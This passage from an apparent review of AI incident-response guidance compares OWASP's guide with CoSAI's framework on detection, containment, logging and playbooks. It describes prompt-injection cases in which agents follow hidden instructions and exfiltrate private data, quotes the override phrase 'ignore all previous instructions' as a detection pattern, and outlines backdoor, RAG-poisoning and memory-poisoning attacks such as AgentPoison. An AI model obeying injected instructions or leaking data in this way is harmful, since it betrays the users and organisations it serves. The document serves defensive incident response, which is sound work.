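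The last case concerns Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web for a user. Security researchers hid instructions in a web page, and the agent followed them when it read the page. It retrieved private data from a site where the user was logged in and sent the data to an outside address. OWASP says OpenAI and others have since introduced defences such as vetting web content for hidden instructions and asking the user to confirm actions.

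The Air Canada and Tay cases caused real harm, whereas EchoLeak and the attack on Operator were demonstrations. A demonstration that harms nobody is not an incident under the OECD's definition, and it is one under OWASP's only because it reveals a raised risk. Applied literally, OWASP's definition would require a company to open an incident each time a tester successfully attacked its chatbot. OWASP avoids this in its training advice by telling organisations to teach employees that not every successful prompt injection needs reporting or escalation.

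### Telling an attack on the AI from an ordinary intrusion

Because the definition is broad, a responder who sees something odd needs to know which kind of specialist to call. OWASP divides an AI system into four layers and lists, for each, signs that the AI itself is compromised and signs of an ordinary compromise.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Signs of AI compromise | Signs of ordinary compromise |
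|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data, parameters, behaviour | Sudden loss of accuracy on one kind of input; changed behaviour after retraining | Corrupted or missing model files |
| Implementation | Code and pipelines that build and serve the model | Burst of queries designed to reconstruct the model; components from unverified sources | Unauthorised use of login keys; hijacked developer account |
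| System | Storage, file systems, computing hardware | Heavy processor use with no training job to explain it; unusual outgoing connections | Intruder in the cloud account; software that secretly mines cryptocurrency |
| Runtime | Live inputs and outputs | Confidential data in answers; repeated queries with small variations | Unauthorised code running beside the model; unexplained gain in privileges |

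The guide's lists of signs of AI compromise and ordinary compromise overlap. Both include a checksum mismatch in a model's files at the model layer. At the system layer, the guide lists heavy processor use as a sign of AI compromise and a cryptocurrency miner as a sign of ordinary compromise, although a miner is an obvious cause of heavy processor use. The MathGPT incident would have matched a sign of ordinary compromise at the runtime layer, unauthorised code, even though a prompt caused it.

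The lists are therefore more reliable for deciding where to look than for determining what happened. For the assistant that emailed the client list to an outsider, the first clue would be at the runtime layer, in the confidential data it sent, but that clue would not show the cause.

### Knowing what the organisation runs

Preparation takes up about 30 of the guide's 81 pages. OWASP starts with the problem that an organisation may not know where it uses AI, since existing applications can contain unlabelled AI features. It suggests classifying each system by its function, its importance to the organisation, the sensitivity of its data and where it runs. A hospital's diagnostic system, for example, might be mission-critical, hold legally protected patient data and run in a cloud provider's data centre. A responder would know from this classification that an outage could endanger patients,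 that privacy law applies and that the provider will have to help.

The inventory covers models, training datasets, agents, guardrails (rules that filter what goes into and comes out of a model), document stores and the vector stores that RAG systems search. OWASP wants each model to have a model card, a document that records its origin, version, checksums, known ways of failing, security test results and target recovery time. The most urgent entries for a responder are probably the earlier versions that the team can restore and the applications that use the model's output.

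OWASP gives particular attention to non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses. One is the service account in the example of the leaking assistant. Disabling that account stops the assistant but may also stop a nightly backup that uses it. A good inventory lets responders check for this first. It also shows which files the account could read, and therefore how much the assistant could have leaked.

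OWASP recommends that the organisation then draw up a chart showing, for each task, who does the work, who answers for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Every critical model should have a named owner. The contact list should include model providers, cloud hosts and regulators, with a backup for anyone who cannot be reached. OWASP also proposes additional roles for the response team. Perhaps the most useful is the model governance lead, who decides whether to roll a model back or switch it off. Without someone in that role, engineers might argue over the decision while the system keeps running.

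For an organisation with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a group of five to seven people who combine response work with other jobs. For one with up to 2,000, it suggests a team of eight to 15, with machine-learning specialists taking weekly turns on call and everyone joining a tabletop exercise each quarter. It says larger organisations should have separate teams and round-the-clock cover. Five to seven people is a lot for a company of 30, which would probably have to depend on outside responders, as the guide allows.

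### Detection rules and what they miss

OWASP advises organisations to send every signal from an AI system, including its prompts, outputs, training jobs and processor use, to the same logging system as their other records. Security staff can then write rules that trigger automatic responses. In one of OWASP's examples, more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address within ten minutes suspend the user's access key and alert the person on call. In another, if an answer contains something resembling a password or secret key, the system blocks the answer and changes the credential.

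The first rule would catch a user who tries one trick after another, but not EchoLeak, where a single email could do the damage. A search for typical phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" would also miss EchoLeak, because its email was written as if to a person. OWASP recommends combining methods. A quick search for suspicious words comes first, then software compares the prompt's meaning with known attacks, another language model judges its intent, and a human reviews the most worrying cases. The extra methods should catch more, but EchoLeak got past a classifier that Copilot already had for detecting prompt injection.

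OWASP also suggests storing a hash, or checksum, of each malicious prompt to detect variations. An ordinary hash changes completely if an attacker alters a single letter, so it finds only exact copies. Comparing prompts by meaning works better.

### From a suspicion to a severity score

Not every alert deserves a full response. Before declaring an incident, OWASP asks responders to consider:

- the type of AI system and its importance
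- how far its function has deteriorated
- whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction
- whether anyone has tampered with or exposed data
- which other operations depend on the system
- what harm could follow, including physical harm
- what the organisation owes to customers, suppliers and regulators

The third item can be the hardest to settle early, and a team that waits to settle it will declare the incident late. OWASP does not rank the items by priority, but a team could reasonably declare an incident based on the potential harm before it knows the cause.

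After declaring an incident, the team scores its severity from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on each of five dimensions, and the highest score becomes the incident's overall score. *GenAI Incident Severity Matrix*, a HackerNoon article by a contributor with the handle kpr, describes what appears to be the same matrix and lists the dimensions as AI functionality, data integrity, operational availability, reputation and remediation effort.

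Suppose the leaking assistant still answers most questions correctly, so the team scores functionality at 2. The client list is highly sensitive, so data scores 4, and the other three dimensions each score 2. The average would be 2.4, which is closer to medium than to high. OWASP's method takes the maximum, 4, so the incident is critical. OWASP's own example has the same pattern of scores and the same result. Taking the maximum keeps lower scores from masking a critical one, and a tired responder can do it in a minute.

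The method can also overstate an incident. A harmless fault that requires costly retraining might score 4 for remediation effort and trigger the most urgent response. The risk of understating an incident is more worrying. None of the five dimensions, as the article names them, is injury to people, so dangerous advice from a medical chatbot could reach the critical level only through another dimension, such as reputation. OWASP allows organisations to modify the matrix, and a hospital would benefit from adding a dimension for patient safety.

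The score determines how quickly the team has to act. For a critical incident, OWASP's example allows 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours for eradication and eight hours to restore service, with an immediate call to executives. A team can switch off an assistant within 15 minutes if somebody already has the authority to do it. Four hours is enough to replace a damaged model with a clean earlier version, but could be far too short to find poisoned data and retrain a large model. An organisation that copies OWASP's figures should first check that it has an earlier version to restore.

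The team also has to estimate the blast radius, meaning everything the incident affects. In an ordinary intrusion this might be a set of machines or a section of the network. OWASP adds the affected versions of the model, the datasets, the applications and other AI systems that use the model's output, and the decisions people made based on that output. If an attacker poisons a bank's fraud-detection model, restoring a clean version does not undo the fraudulent payments the bank has already approved. The bank still has to find those payments, which it can do only if it recorded which version of the model checked each one.

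### Attacks on an organisation's own AI system

The guide's event-specific procedures deal with three kinds of attack, and the section on attacks against AI systems is the broadest. Besides prompt injection and data poisoning, it covers evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to deceive a model. In one example, a piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign led a Tesla's vision system to read the limit as 85 mph. The section also covers data theft through the model's answers, poisoning of RAG document stores and manipulation of agents.

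For detection and analysis, responders collect the AI system's logs, records of users' prompts, logs from connected applications and data from the underlying machines. The prompts are the most useful evidence, but OWASP points out that they may contain confidential information. Responders also look for unusual user behaviour, check whether the data has changed and test whether the model performs as it did before.

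To contain an incident, responders first isolate suspicious sessions. They then limit or suspend accounts that send abnormal numbers of queries, restrict access to the affected model, and isolate any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that may have leaked. They also warn users, for instance not to paste the system's answers into important work until the incident is over.

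To eradicate the cause, responders withdraw suspect model files from every shared location and recompute the checksums of the rest. They replace altered files with trusted copies, clean the training data if they suspect poisoning, and change the keys and passwords in use during the incident. To recover, they must audit the restored model's behaviour, including by trying to repeat the attack, and monitor the service more closely once it resumes. In the review, the team identifies how the attacker got in and what they wanted. It also updates its playbooks and records, and considers sharing an anonymised account with bodies such as MITRE.

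These procedures suit a tampered model better than a poisoned document. OWASP clearly describes RAG poisoning as an attack, but its eradication steps don't include finding the malicious document and deleting it from the document store and the search index. With the leaking assistant, a team that followed the steps literally would check the model's files and training data and leave the hidden sentence in place. The recovery tests might reveal the problem, but only if the testers included the original document.

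The guide has a similar gap for agents. Its containment steps include restricting the roles under which a model runs, which could remove an agent's access to email. No step covers listing what the agent has already done and undoing it where possible, such as deleting a file it shared or cancelling an order it placed. Several other items, including signing code and hardening the model with further training, are long-term preventive measures that belong in the follow-up work. The list does little to help a responder with four hours to finish eradication pick out the urgent items.

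### Attacks on the supply chain

The supply-chain section is for organisations that develop or host models using components from elsewhere. A third-party model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or image triggers. A software library may contain malicious code, as in the PyTorch case, and training data may be poisoned before the organisation receives it.

OWASP recommends checking a model before running it and again while it runs. Before use, the team verifies the model's signature, reviews the documentation for gaps in the record of where the data came from, and scans the files for code that could open network connections or execute commands. Such code needs an explanation, since a model's parameters are only numbers. During use, the team traces what the software does on the machine and looks for signs of an attack, such as a reverse shell (a connection that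 gives a remote attacker control).

OWASP lists backdoor detection tools for teams with advanced skills. One of them, STRIP, alters an input in many random ways and measures the entropy, or spread, of the resulting predictions. Predictions for an ordinary picture should vary as the alterations hide its contents. If the picture contains a backdoor trigger, the model may keep giving the attacker's chosen answer, so low entropy is suspicious. This method works for models that assign inputs to categories, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no short list of possible answers.

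Containment depends on which business processes rely on the model, so OWASP tells responders to identify them before taking it offline. If the model is internal, they remove its container (the isolated environment in which it runs), disable the interfaces other software uses to reach it and disconnect its server. If a supplier provides the model over the internet, they cut the connection and change the associated keys. If a malicious software package caused the incident, they look for every copy of it in both test and live systems.

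In the eradication phase, the team determines how the malicious component got in and whether the attacker moved on to other systems, comparing current files with signed originals if they exist. To recover, it can replace the model, return to an earlier version, retrain on verified data, restrict the model to limited uses or filter its output in the meantime. OWASP asks the team to record the reasons for its choice. During the review, the organisation gets written confirmation from the supplier that the problem is resolved, then tests the repaired version itself.

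OWASP tells teams to preserve compromised files, logs and system traces in the post-incident phase, after they have removed the container. Cichonski and colleagues, like CISA in 2021, have responders copy evidence before they disturb a system. If the team deletes the container first, it may lose the only record of what the malicious code was doing in memory. Teams that adopt OWASP's procedure should instead copy the evidence at the start of containment.

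### Attacks on a model provider

The section on third-party providers addresses organisations that rent a model over the internet and cannot inspect its parameters or training data. OWASP therefore suggests that they regularly send canary inputs, a fixed set of prompts with known good answers. A change in the answers shows that something has happened on the provider's side.

OWASP also names several statistical measures for comparing recent outputs with those from a normal period, including the population stability index. The index is the sum of (a − b) × ln(a / b) over all categories of output, where a is a category's recent share and b is its earlier share. If a model that sorts customers' messages used to mark 10 per cent of them as urgent and now marks 20 per cent, the index is 0.1 × ln(2) plus −0.1 × ln(0.8 / 0.9), or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable,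 so an alarm set at that value would not go off even though the share of urgent messages had doubled. OWASP does not suggest a threshold, so organisations will have to choose one from their own data.

Even a large change does not show what caused it. The provider may have suffered an attack or quietly updated the model, or customers may have had more urgent problems that week. Canary inputs help rule out the last explanation because they stay the same while customers' messages vary. Telling an attack from an update usually requires information that only the provider has.

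When a model provider is compromised, OWASP's guide combines containment, eradication and recovery, since the customer can do little about the cause. The customer changes its access keys and suspends or limits its connection to the provider. It then reassesses every output it received during the compromise, checking them with another provider's model or its own controls. It asks the provider for a root cause, a list of repairs and a timetable, and puts the provider through its approval process again before resuming normal use.

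This reassessment of past outputs is the best step in the section, because it deals with damage that remains after the provider has repaired its model. It is also expensive, and a customer that did not keep the outputs cannot do it. The demands on the provider may have little force unless the contract already requires it to answer. OWASP advises reviewing breach notification duties and audit rights in the post-incident phase, but customers should negotiate them before signing.

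### Failures that nobody caused on purpose

Mayer Brown sorts AI incidents into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI malfunctions. OWASP's definition covers all three, but its event-specific procedures all have "Attacks" in their titles. A team whose model malfunctions has to work out how much of the procedures written for attacks applies.

Air Canada's chatbot is a fair test of the procedures because it is the first of OWASP's own cases. Preparation would help, because the chatbot would have an owner and the response team would include legal and communications staff. Detection might well depend on a complaint from the passenger. In assessing the blast radius, the team would look into how many other customers had received the same wrong answer, which is the most important unknown. After that the procedures offer little. There are no stolen keys to change or altered files to replace,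 and cleaning training data would not guarantee a correct answer about fares. In the review, the team would look for the initial point of compromise and the attacker's aims, neither of which exists. The procedures include no step for correcting the information, contacting the customers who relied on it and honouring what the chatbot promised.

OWASP gives more attention to model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training. It includes drift in the definition and in several detection methods, partly because a drop in accuracy can also be a sign of tampering. If drift is the cause, the usual remedy of returning to an earlier version does not help, because the model has not changed. A shop whose customers have new tastes has to retrain its recommendation model on recent purchases, and an older version would probably perform worse.

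OWASP's guide also prepares teams for discrimination but gives no procedure for repairing it. The guide's sample risk register has an entry for biased outputs, and the guide assigns an ethics and risk adviser to the response team. Suppose a lender finds that its model has unfairly rejected applicants from one group. The lender could reassess past outputs, as in the procedure for third-party providers, but that procedure assumes the system was compromised at some point after it went into use. If the model was biased from its first day, the lender has to review every decision the model influenced, and the guide doesn't explain how to reopen a rejected application.

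OWASP warns that well-meaning employees may paste source code or customer records into a public chatbot, whose provider might store the text or train on it. To prevent this, OWASP recommends educating employees about unapproved tools. Its response procedures omit the obvious first step of asking the provider to delete the text and exclude it from training.

The gap is widest for AI that controls physical machines. OWASP's definition includes a crash by an autonomous vehicle, and an appendix lists 20 possible problems, from overheating to collisions with people. It also names specialists a response team might need, including electricians and emergency medical staff, but has no procedure for using them. OWASP notes that a separate project for physical AI is under way.

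OWASP commissioned the guide to help with security incidents, a narrower purpose than its definition of an incident suggests. The guide also encourages organisations to write their own runbooks for common AI failures. Air Canada could have used it to write most of a runbook for false chatbot answers. The chatbot's owner would switch it off or replace it with a link to the official fare rules. Analysts would search the stored conversations for similar answers and test the chatbot on fare questions before it went back into service. The airline would have to add its own instructions for correcting the false answers and paying the customers who had relied on them.

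## The Coalition for Secure AI's framework of October 2025: telemetry, containment by system design, and machine-readable playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) for language models, RAG systems and agents, and refers readers to existing guides for ordinary incidents. The framework includes a step for finding a malicious document and deleting it from the store that a RAG system searches. OWASP's procedures, published three months earlier, have no such step. The framework's main additions are a list of the records an AI system should keep, containment steps that depend on the system's design, and six sample playbooks in a format meant for software as well as people.

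### The coalition and its members

CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, an international consortium that develops open standards and open-source work. Google announced it at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024, in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. The founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. By November 2025 the coalition had more than 40 partners, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Ten of them were Premier Sponsors: Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Zscaler, Trend Micro, Snyk, Palo Alto Networks, EY and PayPal. Sponsors fund the project, but any developer can take part in the technical work for free.

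The framework comes from one of the coalition's four working groups, which prepares defenders for the effects of AI on cybersecurity. The group's leads are from Cisco and Trend Micro, and the other editors include staff of IBM, Microsoft, Lenovo and Thomson Reuters. Several of these companies sell security products, so they stand to gain from advice to monitor more. They also run AI systems at a scale that few of OWASP's readers match.

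The framework's cover gives its approval date as 27 October 2025. An inner page gives 27 October 2026, which must be a misprint, since CoSAI announced the framework on 30 October 2025 in *Defending AI Systems* (2025). OASIS published the framework outside its standards process, so following it is voluntary.

### AI tasks for the six NIST functions

CoSAI starts from Revision 3 of SP 800-61 and lists the work that an AI system adds under each of NIST's six functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may put a new model into service, how often to update model cards and how soon to disclose a supply chain compromise. It also sets out in contracts what each supplier must do in an incident. Under Identify, it lists datasets, models, prompts and the software they depend on, as well as less obvious places an attacker could reach, such as an agent's memory. Under Protect, it encrypts saved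 models, limits who can query them and filters their inputs and outputs.

Detect consists of monitoring. Under Respond, the team replaces the affected model with a safe copy, slows or blocks traffic, revokes leaked keys and tells affected users. Recover means restoring or retraining from a trusted baseline, then testing the result for accuracy, robustness and fairness before the system returns to full use. Improvement applies the lessons, for example by adding the attacker's prompts to the next round of training.

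Most of these tasks are sensible, but one is misplaced. Under Protect, CoSAI recommends watermarking to deter prompt injection. A watermark helps people recognise text or images that a model produced, but it does not stop a model from following a malicious instruction.

The framework is less consistent about phases. CoSAI adopts NIST's six functions, but its detailed workflow uses the four phases of Revision 2, and its executive summary lists five because it separates containment from eradication and recovery. The steps are much the same either way, but an organisation that copies the summary into its plan and the workflow into its procedures will end up with two sets of phase names in its incident records.

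### Two lists of incidents

The framework also has two taxonomies of incidents. The executive summary lists 11 types in four groups: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias, and misuse. The body lists 20 types in five groups: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. CoSAI tells responders to classify incidents using the body's list.

The incident types listed in the summary and the body overlap only in part. Prompt injection has its own entry in the body, but the summary has only a broader type for crafted inputs that bypass filters. Model drift, unexplainable decisions and deepfakes appear only in the summary. The Air Canada chatbot case would count as "unexpected/harmful outputs" in the summary but has no clear place in the body. The closest entry there, hallucination exploitation, involves someone using a model's false statements to cause harm,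 and nobody exploited the chatbot.

The "rogue agentic AI" entry in the body of CoSAI's framework is broader than CISA's definition. It includes any agent that takes unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when its user says "thanks". It does not require an attacker, so it would cover the assistant that emails a client list to the wrong Anna.

At the end of the document, CoSAI says its work does not cover ethics, fairness, explainability, hallucinations, deepfakes or the generation of phishing messages. The framework's taxonomies still include several of these, so a responder may find an incident listed there but no instructions for handling it.

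The framework attaches codes to attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue CISA's checklist refers to. The code AT1040 means model inversion (recovering private training data from a model's answers) in some tables and evading safety filters in another. Several techniques are the coalition's own proposed additions. It is safer for responders to look up a technique by name in ATLAS before copying its details into a report.

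### Twelve fields to log

CoSAI describes ten kinds of telemetry, including model queries and the messages between an agent and its tools, and names 12 fields as essential. The last column of the table below adds what each could contribute to an investigation.

| Field | What it records | What an investigator can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Time of each action | The order of events across several services |
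| Identity | The user or software account | Who made the request and whose permissions the system used |
| Prompt text | The input to the model | The wording of an injected instruction |
| Completion text | The model's answer | Exactly what the model disclosed or claimed |
| Model name and version | The model that answered | Whether someone had swapped or updated it, and which other answers need checking |
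| Token usage | Length of input and output, in the short pieces of text a model processes | Attempts to copy the model or exhaust its capacity |
| Latency | Response time in milliseconds | When an overload began and ended |
| Retrieved documents | What a RAG system fetched | Which document carried the poison and which other answers relied on it |
| Tool calls | Actions by an agent in other systems | What the agent read, sent, changed or bought |
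| Confidence score | The model's certainty about its output | Inputs that confused the model or deceived it |
| Drift metrics | Changes in inputs and outputs over time | Roughly when the behaviour began to change |
| Trace and session identifiers | Labels that connect records | Which records belong to the same request |

In the case of the leaking assistant, an investigator with these records could start from the tool call that sent the email and follow its trace identifier to the original request and the documents the assistant fetched, including the contractor's. A search for other sessions that retrieved the contractor's document would show whether the assistant leaked anything else. In the case of the wrong Anna, tracing the email the same way would turn up a request to email Anna, an incorrect address and no suspicious document. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart from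 ordinary login and email records.

The 12 fields leave out some useful information. A list of retrieved documents may contain only their names, and an attacker can edit or delete a document after the attack, so the log needs a copy of each document or at least a checksum. No field records changes to an agent's memory, although CoSAI's announcement says the framework tells organisations to monitor memory. The fields also omit the model's settings, which the forensics advice later treats as essential.

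The confidence score may be the hardest field to use, because a chatbot does not usually provide a single reliable measure of its certainty. Engineers can calculate a score from the probabilities of the words it chose, but a fluent but false statement can still score very high.

Complete logs also create a privacy problem. CoSAI advises organisations to add privacy controls, to decide at the design stage how long to keep data, and to rotate old records out when storage is limited. It does not suggest a retention period. Suppose someone uploads a poisoned document in January and the assistant first retrieves it in March. An organisation that deletes prompts after 30 days could not investigate the document unless it kept the upload records for longer.

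### Containment for five designs

CoSAI offers general containment measures for AI systems, such as adding emergency prompt filters, limiting queries and blocking a user. It then adds measures for five common system designs.

| Design | How it works | Containment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Answers from the prompt alone | Check inputs, lower the temperature, filter content |
| Model with memory | Also stores and reuses earlier conversations | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge the conversation history |
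| RAG | Also searches a document store | Quarantine the data source, validate what the search returns |
| Agent | Plans tasks and calls tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that each permission is necessary |
| Agent with RAG | Combines tools with a document store | Combine the steps above, with attention to the connections between components |

The steps for a basic model are the weakest. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, makes the model stick more closely to its most probable answer. This may suppress a leak that occurs in one run out of a hundred, but if following the attacker's instruction is the most probable response, it will not help and could make the leak more frequent. Filters have the limits that EchoLeak exposed.

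Resetting a model's memory removes whatever the attacker planted, but also everything legitimate the model had stored about its users. A team with good records may therefore prefer to delete only the suspicious entries. If several users share one memory, isolating their sessions stops an entry created by one person from influencing answers to another.

RAG systems allow more selective containment. If the malicious document came from a folder that outside contractors can write to, the team can disconnect that folder and leave the rest of the store available. This requires the index to record where each document came from.

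Disabling an agent's tools is probably the most effective step in the table. The agent can still give bad answers, but it can no longer send an email or delete a file. The tool-call log lists what the agent has already done. Neither CoSAI's framework nor OWASP's guide includes a step for reversing those actions, so a team would have to add its own procedure for cancelling orders or recalling files.

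The leaking assistant is an agent with RAG. CoSAI does not say which step should come first for this design, but disabling email is the better start because it stops the leak whatever the cause and gives the team time to look for the document.

### Evidence before containment

Under CoSAI's framework, responders make forensic copies before containment, including the state of the vector store and the model's weights, whereas OWASP's supply-chain procedure leaves copying evidence until last. They also document every containment action and maintain a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence.

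This order prevents mistakes such as resetting a poisoned memory before copying it, which destroys the best evidence of what the attacker planted. Following the rule literally could be dangerous, though, because copying a large document store may take hours, during which an agent could keep sending out customer records.

In the same table, CoSAI gives a more practical rule of containing the incident without destroying evidence. Disabling a tool, revoking a key or suspending a session deletes nothing if the team leaves the underlying system running. Responders can take these steps immediately, then copy the evidence, and only then reset memory, delete documents or rebuild an index. Organisations would do well to mark in their own playbooks which containment steps destroy evidence, so that responders don't have to work this out during an incident.

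According to the forensics advice, the copies should contain the raw output, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the model's settings. Investigators also need records from everything the AI system communicates with, such as web servers, databases and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method of connecting models to outside tools. If the organisation trains models on users' conversations, it must be able to tell which conversations it used. Otherwise a team could remove a poisoned model and then train its replacement on the same poisoned conversations.

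CoSAI suggests five questions for the investigator:

- Did anyone get past the system's guardrails?
- Did an attacker deliberately modify any prompts?
- Did the system produce unexpected and possibly harmful content?
- Did that content include sensitive information that an attacker could have taken?
- Did anyone manipulate data or the system in another way?

The questions about content are useful even when there was no attacker, unlike most of the questions in CISA's 2021 playbook. But none of the five questions covers permissions. In the assistant's case, an investigator should also ask why an account used to answer staff questions could email the client list to an outside address.

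CoSAI recommends that investigators use AI tools to gather facts, summarise evidence and draft reports, but warns that attackers can target these tools. If an investigator gives a language model the records from the leaking assistant, the model will also read the contractor's hidden sentence. It might follow the instruction or leave the sentence out of its summary. The coalition recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. A tool that reads hostile text should not have access to email.

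During eradication, the team's fix depends on what was compromised. It may remove poisoned data and recompute the index, roll a damaged model back to an earlier version, correct the system prompt, or add output filters. The team then tries to reproduce the attack. CoSAI notes that AI systems do not behave identically each time, but does not say how many attempts are enough.

### CACAO, a playbook format for software

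Most playbooks are documents for people to read, but OASIS has a format that software can also read and execute, called CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations). The current version, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, is dated 27 November 2023. A CACAO playbook is a text file in JSON, a common format that stores data as named fields.

The core of the file is a workflow in which each step has an identifier and points to the next. An action step contains one or more commands and names the agent, such as a person or a firewall, that carries them out. CACAO's use of "agent" is unrelated to AI agents. Other step types run tasks in parallel, repeat them, choose between branches or call another playbook. An author can also set a time limit and specify what happens if a step fails.

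Suppose a bank wants to block a suspicious machine. One step could send a command directly to the firewall. The next could be a manual command, which the software displays to the person on call, to phone the machine's owner. If the firewall does not respond within a minute, a failure branch could have a network engineer unplug the machine. The same file can therefore contain both automated steps and decisions the bank wants to leave to people.

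CACAO also makes playbooks easier to share. An author can attach a TLP label and a digital signature. The signature lets the recipient verify who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, which matters because a forged playbook could cause a company's own security software to disconnect its servers. Only the original creator may issue a new version under the same identifier, so anyone else who changes the playbook must give it a new one.

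OASIS Open says that recipients can rarely use a shared playbook without changes, because the systems it controls differ from one organisation to another. A command for one company's firewall may not work on another's.

### A poisoned retrieval store, step by step

One of the framework's six samples covers Poison-RAG, an attack that researchers demonstrated on systems that recommend products or articles. The attacker edits only an item's tags, the short labels that describe it. A RAG system usually finds items by converting text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Changing the tags changes the item's embedding, which changes the questions the system retrieves it for.

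For example, a shop's assistant recommends a popular kettle to customers who ask for one. A competitor with access to the product tags marks the kettle as a discontinued spare part. The kettle's description is still correct, but its embedding has moved away from "kettle", so the assistant stops recommending it. According to CoSAI, the attack is better at hiding popular items than at promoting obscure ones.

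The playbook has six working steps, one decision and an end step.

1. Software inspects new tags for unusual changes in meaning and for their likely effect on how often customers see the item.
2. The workflow branches on whether the software has detected an injected tag. If not, it ends.
3. If so, the system temporarily removes the item from the index, so that searches no longer return it.
4. An alert goes to the team responsible for the tags, with the suspicious tags and their scores.
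5. A person reviews the tags and removes, corrects or approves each one.
6. The system recomputes the embeddings of the approved items and rebuilds the index.
7. The system records the incident in the security log and marks it for long-term monitoring.
8. The workflow ends.

A responder trained on ordinary intrusions might omit the rebuild in step 6. The search uses embeddings, which are numbers calculated earlier from the tags, rather than the tags themselves. If the team corrects the tags but leaves the old embeddings in place, the assistant will continue to hide the kettle.

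Step 3 is more questionable. If the attacker wants to hide a rival's kettle, removing it from the index hides it completely until somebody finishes the review. An attacker could even add obviously suspicious tags to trigger the removal. For a product, restoring the last approved tags would be better containment. Removal suits a document with a hidden malicious instruction, since keeping it available has no comparable benefit.

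The sample also lacks a step for copying evidence, contrary to CoSAI's own advice on preservation. The tag correction and the rebuild both overwrite information that would show what the attacker did, so a team should copy the item, its tags, its embedding and the editing history before step 5. It should also search for other items edited by the same account, and check after the rebuild that the assistant recommends the kettle again.

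The playbook would miss the attack on the leaking assistant at the start, because the contractor hid the instruction in the document's body and the software inspects only tags. The later steps work with small changes. The team removes the document from the index, reviews it, deletes it from the shared folder and rebuilds the index. If the document stays in the folder, the next automatic index update may bring it back.

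### The other five samples

The samples vary in how much of a response they cover:

- **Training data poisoning.** Software scans a dataset for anomalies and a person compares the results with known patterns. The playbook covers only detection and has no steps for cleaning the data or retraining the model.
- **Prompt injection through several channels.** The response depends on where the malicious text came from. The system suspends the session if a user typed it, filters or removes it if it was in a retrieved document, or takes the agent offline if it was in the agent's configuration.
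- **Memory injection.** In this attack, called MINJA, a user asks seemingly harmless questions that lead an agent to store false reasoning, which it later uses when answering other people. Responders isolate the affected memory, send a snapshot to analysts and delete the malicious entries.
- **AgentPoison.** An attacker plants records in an agent's memory or document store that the agent retrieves only when a request contains certain words. Responders isolate the records, inspect them, purge them and update the index.
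- **Cloud credential theft.** An attacker tricks a server into requesting temporary login keys from its cloud provider. Responders isolate the server, revoke the keys, reduce its permissions, investigate what the attacker took, and notify regulators and customers.

AgentPoison is especially hard to detect. According to CoSAI, it made three test agents carry out the attacker's aim in at least 63 per cent of attempts, while reducing their accuracy on ordinary requests by no more than 1 per cent. A team monitoring average accuracy or drift would probably miss the attack.

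Only the credential-theft playbook tells responders to notify customers. Its case study is the 2019 Capital One breach, in which an attacker took the data of more than 106 million people. This is the only actual breach among the framework's five case studies, and the other four summarise research attacks. CoSAI's account of the breach involves no AI system, but CoSAI presents the case studies in its announcement as real-world evidence of attacks on AI.

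None of the playbooks is ready for software to execute as written, though the announcement also calls them "immediately usable". Five of the six omit the field that identifies the CACAO version, and their action steps contain descriptions instead of commands. They also use a "decision" step, which is not one of CACAO's step types. The training-data sample is much closer to the specification, but does not name an agent to carry out its commands. None of the samples includes a branch for a step that fails. They are useful as flowcharts, which a security team could turn into working CACAO files after choosing its own tools and commands.

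### Incidents without a playbook

Four of the six samples concern poisoned data, documents or memory. The framework's remaining playbooks cover prompt injection and stolen cloud credentials. Of the 20 types in the body's list, 14 have no sample of their own:

- tampering with a system's input data
- model theft, model inversion and fooling a model with altered inputs
- jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules), harmful output from harmless prompts, and rogue agents
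- abuse of an AI service and attacks through software libraries
- all five types of user-interaction incident, including malicious code, phishing and cultural bias

The executive summary tells organisations to maintain playbooks for bias and model drift, but the framework includes no sample for either. The omission is understandable for bias, which the coalition excludes from its work. The lack of a sample for model theft is more surprising, because several members develop valuable models and the summary gives model leakage as an example of what a playbook might cover.

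Because the framework has no playbook for rogue agents, a team might try the sample playbook for prompt injection on an agent that sends money to the wrong account. That workflow ends if its software finds no injected prompt, so if the agent made a mistake, nobody would disable it or alert the security team. A simple correction would be to ask first whether the agent's action was authorised, and to ask about its cause after containment.

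### Duties of providers, customers and staff

CoSAI divides responsibility between providers and consumers of AI. Providers include companies that develop base models, build agents or host models for others. They are responsible for making the model robust and safe, securing the machines it runs on and supplying standard guardrails. Consumers are application developers and the organisations that use their applications. They are responsible for controlling prompts and the information the model receives, filtering content in their own applications, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents.

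Under this division, the customer is responsible for noticing an attack, but the evidence may be on the provider's machines. CoSAI therefore recommends that contracts define the role of each party in an incident, including the cloud service and the software that connects models to tools. It does not suggest specific terms, such as how quickly a provider must deliver its logs.

An organisation can also be both a provider and a consumer. The agency with the leaking assistant is a consumer because it rents a model, but it would also be a provider if it had built the agent itself. Neither list explicitly includes setting the permissions of the assistant's account. The agency chose those permissions, so it should assume they are its responsibility unless its contract provides otherwise.

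The framework offers a sample matrix that assigns work within an organisation to four roles, including "responsible" (does the task) and "accountable" (has the final say).

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
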